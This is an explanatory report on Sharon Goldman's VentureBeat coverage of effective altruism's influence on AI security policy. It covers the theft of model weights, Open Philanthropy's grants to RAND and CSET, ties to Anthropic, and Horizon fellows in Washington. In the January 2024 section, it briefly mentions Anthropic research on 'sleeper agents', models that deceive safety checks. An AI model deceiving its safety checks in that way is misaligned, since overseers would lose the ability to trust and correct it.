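# Sharon Goldman's VentureBeat reporting on effective altruism and AI security policy

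## The three articles and their background

Sharon Goldman is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence. In December 2023 and January 2024, she wrote three articles for the technology news site VentureBeat about the security of advanced AI models and the people who shape government policy on it. The first was a fairly conventional security story. In the second, she wrote that many of the people and institutions in the first had links to effective altruism, a movement with firm views on the dangers of AI, and that she had not mentioned this. For the third, she asked people outside the movement what they thought of its influence.

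Goldman had covered AI for less than two years when she wrote the three articles. She recalled in *A new day, a new dawn, a new role on the AI beat* that she started covering AI in April 2022 and moved to Fortune after two years at VentureBeat. Her earliest articles on Fortune's author page date from late March 2024. Chris Roush reported in *Goldman launches Ground Level AI* (2026) that she left Fortune in June 2026 to start a newsletter and podcast.

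### Effective altruism, its money and model weights

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, above all human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, known as existential risk. Critics object that this focus draws attention away from harms that are already measurable, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity failures.

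The main funder in Goldman's story is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, as the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave grants to two research organisations whose staff Goldman quoted. One is RAND, a large US nonprofit that does policy research, much of it on national security. Jason Matheny has led RAND since July 2022. The other is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Georgetown University set up in 2019 with Open Philanthropy money.

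By the end of 2023 the effective altruism (EA) movement had been in the news for a year, mostly for bad reasons. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and whom a jury convicted of fraud a year later. FTX had held a $500 million stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A few weeks after the collapse, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru (2022) complained in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the scandal was getting much more attention than EA's hold on the AI research agenda. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Goldman wrote that every non-employee director had EA connections. She had spent much of the year trying to understand the movement, which is partly why the omission in her first article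 bothered her.

That article was about model weights. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number attached. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the network's predictions. The final values, called weights, determine how well the model performs. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone who has it can run the model. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, so that customers send in text and get text back, or it can publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". AI security, in the sense of protecting models from theft and misuse, therefore depends first on who can copy the file.

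The question had become a matter of federal policy a few weeks earlier, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

### 15 December 2023: one file at Anthropic

Goldman published *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* in VentureBeat on a Friday. It centers on Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who had joined nine months earlier after 11 years at Google. Anthropic then had about 300 employees, and Clinton's small team handled everything from data protection to physical security. He told Goldman he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about the file containing Claude's weights, which was about a terabyte.

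Clinton said Anthropic worried more about proliferation than about losing a file worth a lot of money. Anyone who stole the whole file would have the whole network, so criminals, terrorists or a well-resourced state might get hold of a powerful model and use it as they liked. He said no one was yet an expert in AI security, so he hired good security engineers who could learn quickly. He also expected attackers to get much better at finding software flaws, so that within a year or two organisations would have to patch their software every day instead of on a regular patching day.

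Goldman paired this with a new RAND report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Matheny himself. It was an interim version, as Nevo, Karpur and colleagues noted in the final one. The five researchers explained that weights deserve more protection than other parts of a system because they are the product of everything expensive in training (the computing power, the prepared data, the improvements to the algorithms), and a thief gets all of it for a tiny fraction of the cost. They counted about 40 distinct ways to steal weights, such as entering a building without authorisation, using a compromised login or tampering with a supplier's product. Lahav told Goldman that some of the methods were classics of information security and others might be unique to AI. The researchers stressed that attackers already used these methods,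 though this does not show that anyone had used them to steal weights from a leading laboratory. The only leak of weights Goldman mentioned was that of Meta's original Llama model in March 2023.

Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center for reducing biological and technological risks, was worried about the models that would follow those of 2023. He thought it "eminently plausible" that within two years models would matter for national security, for instance because someone could misuse them to develop biological weapons, and that the industry was not on track to protect the weights by then. His forecast has held up reasonably well, at least on capabilities. In October 2025, just within the two years, Open Philanthropy wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that leading systems outperformed human experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens. Open Philanthropy is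 not a neutral judge, since it had helped fund Nevo's centre and was appealing for more donors, and doing well on such tasks falls short of building a weapon.

Goldman devoted a good part of the article to people who thought the alarm was excessive. She cited a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others. They argued for measuring marginal risk, meaning the harm an openly available model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. They wrote that the evidence for this added risk was "quite limited", while open models encouraged competition, sped up innovation and let outsiders inspect them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology recommended the brief to policymakers inclined to describe model weights as munitions.

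Two engineers went further. Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that security usually comes from openness, because anyone can look for faults, whereas a system that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, thought it was too late for restriction because capable weights were already public and people knew how to train more. He also argued that open research produced the tools defenders needed. Heather Frase of CSET gave the article's best reply. She said that ordinary open-source software mostly puts the person who installs it at risk, whereas the likely victim of an open model is someone else, such as the target of a deepfake scam, who never chose to run anything.

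The two camps differed more in tone than in substance. Clinton agreed that the open models available then did not pose the risks he feared most, so he thought governments should regulate the most advanced models first. The Stanford brief assessed present evidence while Nevo warned about the future, so both could be right. Falcon's claim that nobody can control weights is harder to reconcile with the RAND report, and that dispute has continued. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them, while the industry pushes for open models and a White House adviser champions them.

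The article told readers that serious people doubted the case for locking weights away, so it was not one-sided. But Goldman did not mention effective altruism anywhere in it, so her readers lacked one way to judge how much the agreement among the people who were worried was worth. She wrote that Clinton was "far from alone", then brought in the White House, OpenAI and RAND as if each had reached the same view separately. If some of them belonged to one intellectual community, with some of the same funding, their view could still be correct, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

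### 19 December 2023: the story she missed

Four days later, Goldman returned to the subject in a VentureBeat column, *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. The aggregator Best of AI (2023) dates the column to Tuesday, 19 December, and Goldman wrote in it that the first article had come out "on Friday", so that article appeared on 15 December. She also wrote that she had, at least in part, missed the story, though she withdrew nothing from the first article.

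Two things had changed her mind. A US expert on AI policy, whom she did not name, told her that anyone not looking for EA influence was missing the story. And the day after her own article appeared, Politico published one by Bordelon on RAND's part in the executive order. (Senator Ted Cruz, in a letter to RAND for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), also dates Bordelon's article to 16 December.) Goldman credited Bordelon's article with showing her the missing link.

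Her own work then took at most three days. She searched the web, read the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the movement post and argue, and asked Nevo further questions about EA connections at RAND. She then listed seven points about grants, board seats, public profiles, talks and career advice that tied people in her first article, and their employers, to the movement. Most of this information was public, and people and organisations had published much of it about themselves. It is therefore good evidence of affiliation but poor evidence of what anyone did in a meeting at the White House, and Goldman did not claim that it showed the latter. Nevo is the only person on her list whose reply appears in the column.

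Goldman attributed three other claims to Politico: that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements, that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that Matheny and Alstott were well-known effective altruists. She had no source of her own for the claim about the order. She also admitted she had missed an earlier piece by Bordelon on EA's network in Washington, almost certainly his October investigation of Open Philanthropy's funding of AI fellows. Sage Lazzaro (2023) had summarised that investigation in Eye on AI, the Fortune newsletter that Goldman later co-wrote.

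Goldman ended the column by arguing for disclosure. She thought the beliefs of people working in AI security mattered, even though most organisations are short of security skills and might accept anyone competent. In her view, these people were helping to settle questions that would shape regulation and the development of AI for decades. Disclosure would let policymakers allow for an adviser's outlook, which they might otherwise miss because, according to her unnamed expert, they tended not to think of AI as a field with ideological agendas.

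RAND does disclose its funding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, lists Open Philanthropy among the donors behind the research and states that donors have no influence over findings. But Goldman was asking about belief systems, which research institutions do not normally disclose, and it is not obvious that they should. A reader can check whether 40 ways of stealing a file are real without knowing what the researchers think about human extinction. Her argument is stronger for forecasts and priorities, where the reader has to rely on the expert's judgement. It is strongest for journalists, who choose which experts to quote together and can briefly say how they are connected.

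Goldman's column did not accuse RAND, Anthropic or Open Philanthropy of breaking a rule or hiding a grant, and she included Nevo's complaint that Politico had made normal policy research sound like a conspiracy. Her language was stronger than her claims. She mentioned that many people called EA's adherents "cult-like", and the phrase "widening web" in the headline suggests growth, although she did not compare the network's size with its size at any earlier date.

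### January 2024: asking people outside the movement

The third article, *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, appeared in VentureBeat in mid-January. In it, Goldman referred to new Anthropic research on "sleeper agents", models that deceive safety checks. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the EA Forum, lists the Anthropic paper under 12 January 2024.

Goldman wanted to know what AI and policy leaders thought of all this if they belonged to neither EA nor its opposite, effective accelerationism, whose followers want AI to advance as fast as possible. She asked whether other companies that build language models worried as much as Anthropic about stolen weights, and whether people in Washington understood how far EA had influenced work on AI security. She used "AI security" and "AI safety" interchangeably. The distinction matters a little because safety also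 covers whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and EA's involvement in safety research does not by itself show influence over rules against theft.

Goldman again said openly that Bordelon's reporting had prompted hers. The harshest phrases in the article come from him or his sources, among them the "small army" of adherents in the capital and an anonymous biosecurity researcher's "epic infiltration". Her own contribution was a set of interviews with six people:

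- Nick Frosst, co-founder of Cohere, which builds language models for businesses
- Yoav Shoham, co-founder of AI21 Labs, a model developer in Tel Aviv
- Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND
- Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company
- Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense who then ran the consultancy Gladstone AI
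- Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group

This group suited her question about companies but was less suited to her question about Washington, since it included a former official but nobody then serving in Congress or the administration. Being outside EA also didn't make the six disinterested. Frosst and Shoham competed with Anthropic for customers. Beall soon left Gladstone to launch what he believed to be the first super PAC (a type of US campaign-spending group) for AI safety, as Goldman reported that March in VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*.

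## Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and CSET

The funding is the easiest part of Goldman's and Bordelon's story to check because Open Philanthropy published its grants. Goldman repeated Politico's figure of more than $15 million for RAND in 2023, and Senator Cruz later wrote $16 million. Both figures are too low, since Open Philanthropy awarded RAND about $26 million that year, and possibly $30 million.

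### What "at Matheny's discretion" meant

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and that Open Philanthropy began as a vehicle for its giving. Open Philanthropy's staff chose recipients and recommended grants. Good Ventures lists some of the same grants on its own site, so adding up both lists counts some of the money twice.

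Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the first gift. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and its president, Matheny, had discretion over which RAND programmes to spend it on.

A discretionary gift, which comes without a set question, is unusual for RAND. Its studies normally start with a question from a sponsor, often a federal agency. Matheny described the usual arrangement to Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk: sponsors "own the question. We own the results." He also said that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money, in absolute terms, as in its early years, and he gave foundations much of the credit.

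Matheny used the April grant to start a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. A grant of $10.5 million followed in October, also on Muehlhauser's recommendation. Matheny split it between the training programme, the research fund, RAND's own graduate school and a new centre for research on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy filed both grants under "potential risks from advanced AI", although most of this work seems ordinary for a think tank.

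Matheny's freedom to choose is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because a donor that already knows and likes a person's priorities has little need to give instructions. Open Philanthropy said it made the April gift partly because it admired his work at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Muehlhauser had also handled the grant that launched CSET under Matheny in 2019.

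### Adding up the grants

Bordelon published his investigation on 13 October 2023. He counted the April gift and another $10 million that RAND received in May for biosecurity, for a total of $15.5 million. The October gift was separate. Open Philanthropy described it as following the April support and filed it under AI, not biosecurity. Bordelon could hardly have included a gift made the same month, but Politico was still using the old total in December.

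Cruz's figure of $16 million equals the April and October grants combined, so he probably counted the AI funding but not the biosecurity funding.

| Who counted | April, $5.5m | May, $10m | October, $10.5m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon, then Goldman | yes | yes | no | $15.5m |
| Cruz (probably) | yes | no | yes | $16m |
| All three gifts | yes | yes | yes | $26m |

The May figure is the least certain. By May 2024, Open Philanthropy listed a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team had recommended. This is probably the gift Bordelon reported, perhaps after Open Philanthropy had added to it. If so, the three gifts total $30 million.

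Goldman wrote in VentureBeat that Open Philanthropy had given CSET $100 million, which is nearly right. Bordelon listed $55 million before the 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021, a total of $97 million, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives the same total. Goldman may have rounded up. The first grant was meant to last five years, according to a copy of the grant page in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*.

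### A small share of RAND, a large share of one centre

CSET depended on this money. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy funded it almost entirely, and CSET's spokesperson confirmed that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor. RAND relied on it much less. Schneider put RAND's annual revenue at over $350 million and its staff at nearly 2,000. The $26 million in gifts would be 7.4% of $350 million, or 8.6% if the biosecurity gift was $14 million. These shares are on the high side, since revenue was above $350 million and RAND could spread the gifts over several years. Over three years, $26 million would be about 2.5% of annual revenue.

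RAND could have done without Open Philanthropy's grants, but a small centre inside it, such as Nevo's Meselson Center, might not have. Nevo told Goldman that the centre was the youngest at RAND and one of the smallest, with a handful of researchers and enough funding to grow.

RAND's revenue is about $175,000 per employee, so as a rough estimate, a ten-person centre there might cost $1.75 million a year, or 0.5% of RAND's revenue. A $10 million gift would fund it for more than five years.

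Goldman reported that Open Philanthropy helped fund both the Meselson Center and the report on model weights. She gave no amounts, so her reporting doesn't show how much of that work it paid for. The labels on the grants don't show this either, because money for biosecurity, AI or both could have paid for Nevo's time. He described the centre's work up to then as mostly biological, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but he was also the lead author of the report on model weights.

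### Whether the money steered the research

In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter published the day before Goldman's column, Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023) that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to its money beyond naming an area it wanted a think tank to work on. But he said think tanks find that kind of money hard to refuse, and that it had a "chilling effect" by making policy people who thought existential risk was getting too much attention reluctant to say so on the record. In his account, think tanks then repeated one another and Washington heard what sounded like a consensus, which can happen without anyone altering a finding.

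RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Bordelon that the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". This answered a different charge, because such guidelines protect the conclusions of studies RAND has already decided to do but don't affect which studies it takes on. By Matheny's own account, the sponsor normally has the final say on the question.

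CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, went further, claiming that CSET had complete discretion over its choice of research projects as well as its recommendations. She also pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI was already doing. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

The chilling effect is hard to test because the people who could best confirm it are the ones who won't speak. Two of the sharpest critics in Bordelon's October article, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, worked at universities. That fits his claim that think-tank staff kept quiet, though academics may just be easier to quote.

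While working at RAND, Marek Posard argued in Barron's that the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists was a distraction for AI policy. He told VentureBeat's Sharon Goldman that RAND was "not set up" for anyone to push an ideological agenda. One employee speaking freely shows that criticism was possible at RAND, but not that it was easy. Other employees had raised worries about RAND's AI work at an internal meeting, which Bordelon learned about from a recording he obtained.

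The money clearly affected what RAND worked on, because Matheny used it to start new programmes, which is a normal use of grants. It is plausible that the money also kept critics quiet, but there is little evidence for this. Neither Goldman's articles nor Bordelon's October investigation contains an example of donors changing results.

Grant records show who paid, how much, when and for what declared purpose, but not what the same researchers would have concluded with other funding. Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner noted, so agreement between a donor and a grantee is weak evidence that the money caused it. A better test would compare RAND's work on AI before and after April 2023, or compare studies of the same question by groups with different donors.

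### The House letter on AI safety awards

Some members of Congress had a related worry about public money. The 2023 executive order gave new AI work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would fund outside research. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about how the agency would choose the recipients.

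House Science Committee leaders complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism, and that the field disagreed about its own definitions. They wanted NIST to award the research money openly and hold recipients to normal scientific standards, and they asked for a briefing (House Science Committee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

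The six did not name any organisation as a planned recipient. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company, who said that RAND was one of the groups NIST intended to fund and that members and staff of the committee were concerned about its ties to Open Philanthropy. The letter's footnotes offer some support for this, as they cite a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research without academic peer review.

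Heather Vaughan, a committee spokesperson, said on the record that NIST staff told the committee's staff on 2 November that the agency planned to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition or a public notice. She said NIST then did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or a congressional briefing on 11 December. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the two groups.

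RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". It is unclear whether RAND ever got an award. Goldman wrote in January that "even Congress" had expressed concern about a partnership between NIST and RAND. That goes further than a letter from six members of Congress, who did not name RAND.

The institute survived under a new name, CAISI, but it has never had much money. According to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026), Senator Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to establish it, and Congress approved up to $10 million more in January 2026 to expand it. Open Philanthropy's October 2023 gift to RAND was larger than either sum. When the government spends so little on a subject, a single private donor can matter a great deal, even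 without attaching conditions.

### The funding since 2023

Open Philanthropy kept giving to RAND after the bad press, at first in smaller amounts. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* dates a $2.5 million gift for the training programme and the research fund to April 2024. A $5 million gift followed, probably in July. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million that Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, divided among the same four purposes as the October 2023 gift.

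In September 2025, Open Philanthropy made the largest of its later grants to RAND, $10 million over three years for Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which copies the funder's grant descriptions, lists the grant. With this grant, Open Philanthropy backed a specific project instead of leaving the choice to Matheny.

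RAND runs Canary with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Donors working through a joint fund called the Audacious Project had already provided about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Open Philanthropy's five later gifts to RAND also total $26 million, which brings its total since April 2023 to at least $52 million.

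Moskovitz also had a stake in Anthropic, having joined its $124 million funding round in 2021. Critics told Bordelon that the rules Open Philanthropy's grantees favoured, such as licences for advanced AI, would protect leading companies like Anthropic from competition. Levine replied that such rules would burden the big companies most, and called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz said he would put any returns into his philanthropy.

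According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer addresses the suspicion that he would profit personally. It does less about the institutional conflict, since a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. If the charity kept the shares, they are probably worth far more now. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

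Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given away about $7 billion since it began and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Its grants to RAND are less than 1% of that total, and much of the rest has gone to global health and animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage", though Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

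Coefficient's funding sources may be about to change. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and many employees can now afford large donations too. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for new giving from AI fortunes. Berger said that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had little idea how much would come. But if Smith is right, people who run Anthropic will fund some of the research on how governments should regulate it.

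## Personal ties at RAND and Anthropic, and fellows in Washington

Most of Goldman's seven points were about people rather than grants. She numbered the points but did not rank them by importance, though a seat with power over a company's board matters far more than a talk at a half-day event.

### Posts, profiles and a book club

Matheny had the strongest tie. While running RAND, he was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and select part of its board, eventually a majority. Goldman wrote in VentureBeat that his term would end on 31 December 2023. Bordelon dated its start to that September, so the two posts overlapped for about four months. RAND's spokesperson, Hiday, told Bordelon that the seat had gone through a conflict-of-interest review and that Matheny was "financially disinterested". But a trustee with no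 financial stake can still care how the company does. In her first article, Goldman had treated an Anthropic executive and a RAND report as separate sources on the danger of stolen weights, though Matheny, one of the report's five authors, was an Anthropic trustee.

Her list left out another formal link, which Bordelon had reported in October. In autumn 2023 Muehlhauser, who recommended Open Philanthropy's AI grants to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four directors, and RAND's president had a say in who sat on that board. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and neither reporter suggested that the two men traded favours. Still, readers would probably have wanted to know about this link more than about most of the links Goldman listed.

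Goldman wrote that all five people who wrote the weights report were strongly connected to the EA community, but she quoted evidence only for Nevo. His profile on EA Hub, a directory for people in the movement, clearly stated his affiliation. It read "I'm excited about almost anything EA-related" and offered help with other people's EA plans. For Matheny and Alstott, she could at least point to Politico's description of them as well-known effective altruists. She gave no evidence for Lahav or Karpur, and in January she repeated that Lahav had close ties without saying what they were. She may have been right about both, but she gave readers no way to check.

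Clinton's links to effective altruism were a talk and a book club. In August 2023 he spoke at the "Existential InfoSec Forum", an EA-funded event for security specialists who wanted to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He also ran an information-security book club for "anyone who considers themselves EA-aligned" with an Anthropic colleague, Wim van der Schoot. The talk is weak evidence of a tie, since security executives speak at many events. Running the book club suggests that he identified with the movement, or at least wanted to recruit from it, because the club's stated reason was that "EA needs more skilled infosec folk". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Goldman also listed, was likewise urging people in the movement to consider work securing advanced AI systems.

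Goldman noted that Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, but wrongly called him the CEO of Open Philanthropy. Two months earlier, Bordelon had described him as its former CEO and current director of AI strategy. The mistake hardly affects her point, since he was still a senior figure at the funder. Bordelon also reported that Karnofsky had once been roommates with Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive.

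Mathews and Goldman (2025) later revealed, in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 without the company announcing it. He was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing the risks of powerful models. The hire shows how easily people moved between the funder and the company, though it doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong in 2023.

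### Nevo's explanation and Posard's

Nevo told Goldman that the many connections shouldn't surprise her. He said the EA community was until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had been in the field for long had "a decent chance" of having dealt with it in some way.

This explains the ties well. In almost any small field, people have met at the same events and taken money from the same few funders, so such contacts don't show that anyone coordinated. It is a less complete account of Nevo himself, whose involvement went beyond meeting people in the community. Mark Beall, who helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also remembered the history differently. He told VentureBeat that defence officials had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that his department had invested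 heavily in AI safety, though he and Nevo may have meant different things by safety.

If anything, Nevo's answer strengthens Goldman's case that journalists should tell readers about the ties, since it means that many of the field's early specialists came from one community. Outsiders often did not know this. Dan deBeaubien of the SANS Institute, for example, had heard of EA but seemed to think it was more of an ethical AI organisation.

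Posard, the RAND sociologist who had called the EA debate a distraction, also defended RAND by telling Goldman that its "secret sauce" was diversity of thought, which came from people's different backgrounds, disciplines and experience. That is plausible for an organisation with nearly 2,000 staff, but it applies less to a report with five authors or a centre with a handful of researchers, where one outlook could easily prevail.

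### How a Horizon fellowship works

Goldman referred readers to Bordelon on government fellows and did no reporting of her own on them. Most of the detail on 2023 comes from his October investigation for Politico. It focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with expertise in AI or biotechnology and places them in government offices and think tanks.

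Horizon began inside Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot contracted for OpenAI for a few months, then helped launch CSET, where he met many technical people who wanted to work on policy but found few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a first group of fellows in 2022. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he ran the project independently and the plan was always to turn it into a separate organisation with several funders. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

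Fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy gets made. They then talk with possible hosts, and if both sides agree, Horizon funds one or two years of full-time work. In 2023, most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates generally got $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay well below private-sector levels because he wanted people who would later stay on for a government salary. By his account, the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on.

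People disagree most about how fellows were selected. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a Google document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, saying the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to share any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page did not include the wording about catastrophic risks.

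The document doesn't quite contradict the denials, because being interested in a subject doesn't mean holding a particular belief about it. Still, an ambitious applicant would have understood that showing this interest would help. The document fits less well with Levine's statement that Open Philanthropy had no "active role" in choosing, training or placing fellows, because Open Philanthropy was editing a description of whom the programme wanted. In the 2026 call for applications, as Rutgers circulated it, applicants are asked for a "demonstrated interest in emerging technology" but not for policy experience.

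### What the law permits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law, lets outside employers lend staff to federal agencies and keep paying them. USGS's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program Guidance* lists state and local governments, universities and certain kinds of nonprofit as eligible lenders. The current regulation in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules, lets the head of an agency make an assignment for up to two years. The agency can pay all, part or none of the cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, so an eligible nonprofit can legally lend it an employee for free.

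Bordelon wrote that the IPA also covers fellows on Capitol Hill. That looks doubtful, since the regulation applies to federal agencies, and Congress has its own ethics rules for fellows paid by outsiders.

Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to people on IPA assignments, according to older guidance from the government's personnel office, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*. But that law mostly concerns the finances of the official and the official's employer, and generally doesn't cover a donor who funds the employer, which is the relationship that worried Horizon's critics. Under the guidance, agencies also should not use the programme to help people change careers, and should not offer permanent jobs to people on loan. This is in tension with Horizon's aim of starting people on long careers in government, at least for fellows who serve under the IPA.

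### Where the fellows worked in 2023

Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET.

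It is much harder to find out what the fellows did. Bordelon wrote that fellows in Congress appeared to have direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page, which said fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues", and photographs of at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. This evidence shows that they had access and that the programme expected them to draft legislation, but it doesn't connect any fellow to any clause of a bill.

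The offices' replies give a more mixed picture of the fellows' work. Young's spokesperson said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement" in AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person full-time. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, the case where an answer would have mattered most. Zwetsloot gave the Chronicle examples of fellows whose work had little to do with human extinction, such as one who helped run the health department's free COVID test and mask programme.

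### The argument over conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows did. He told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or brief lawmakers if their backers might benefit. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress", he said.

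Stretton's rule is sensible, but that description is loose because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company. Its ties to the industry came through Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, staff such as Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, and a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which Levine said was for safety work and bought no equity. A donor with strong convictions can distort policy as much as one who owns shares, so Stretton's rule might matter even if no one stood to make money.

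David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the fellows being paid through an intermediary, Horizon. The arrangement suggested to him an attempt to mask where they came from, and he wanted "full disclosure". He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby using a foundation, supposedly at arm's length, to pay for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices. The charge of masking seems too strong, since Horizon listed its fellows online and Open Philanthropy had a web page about the programme. But Levine and Zwetsloot could have met much of Skaggs' objection by giving figures. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows after the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

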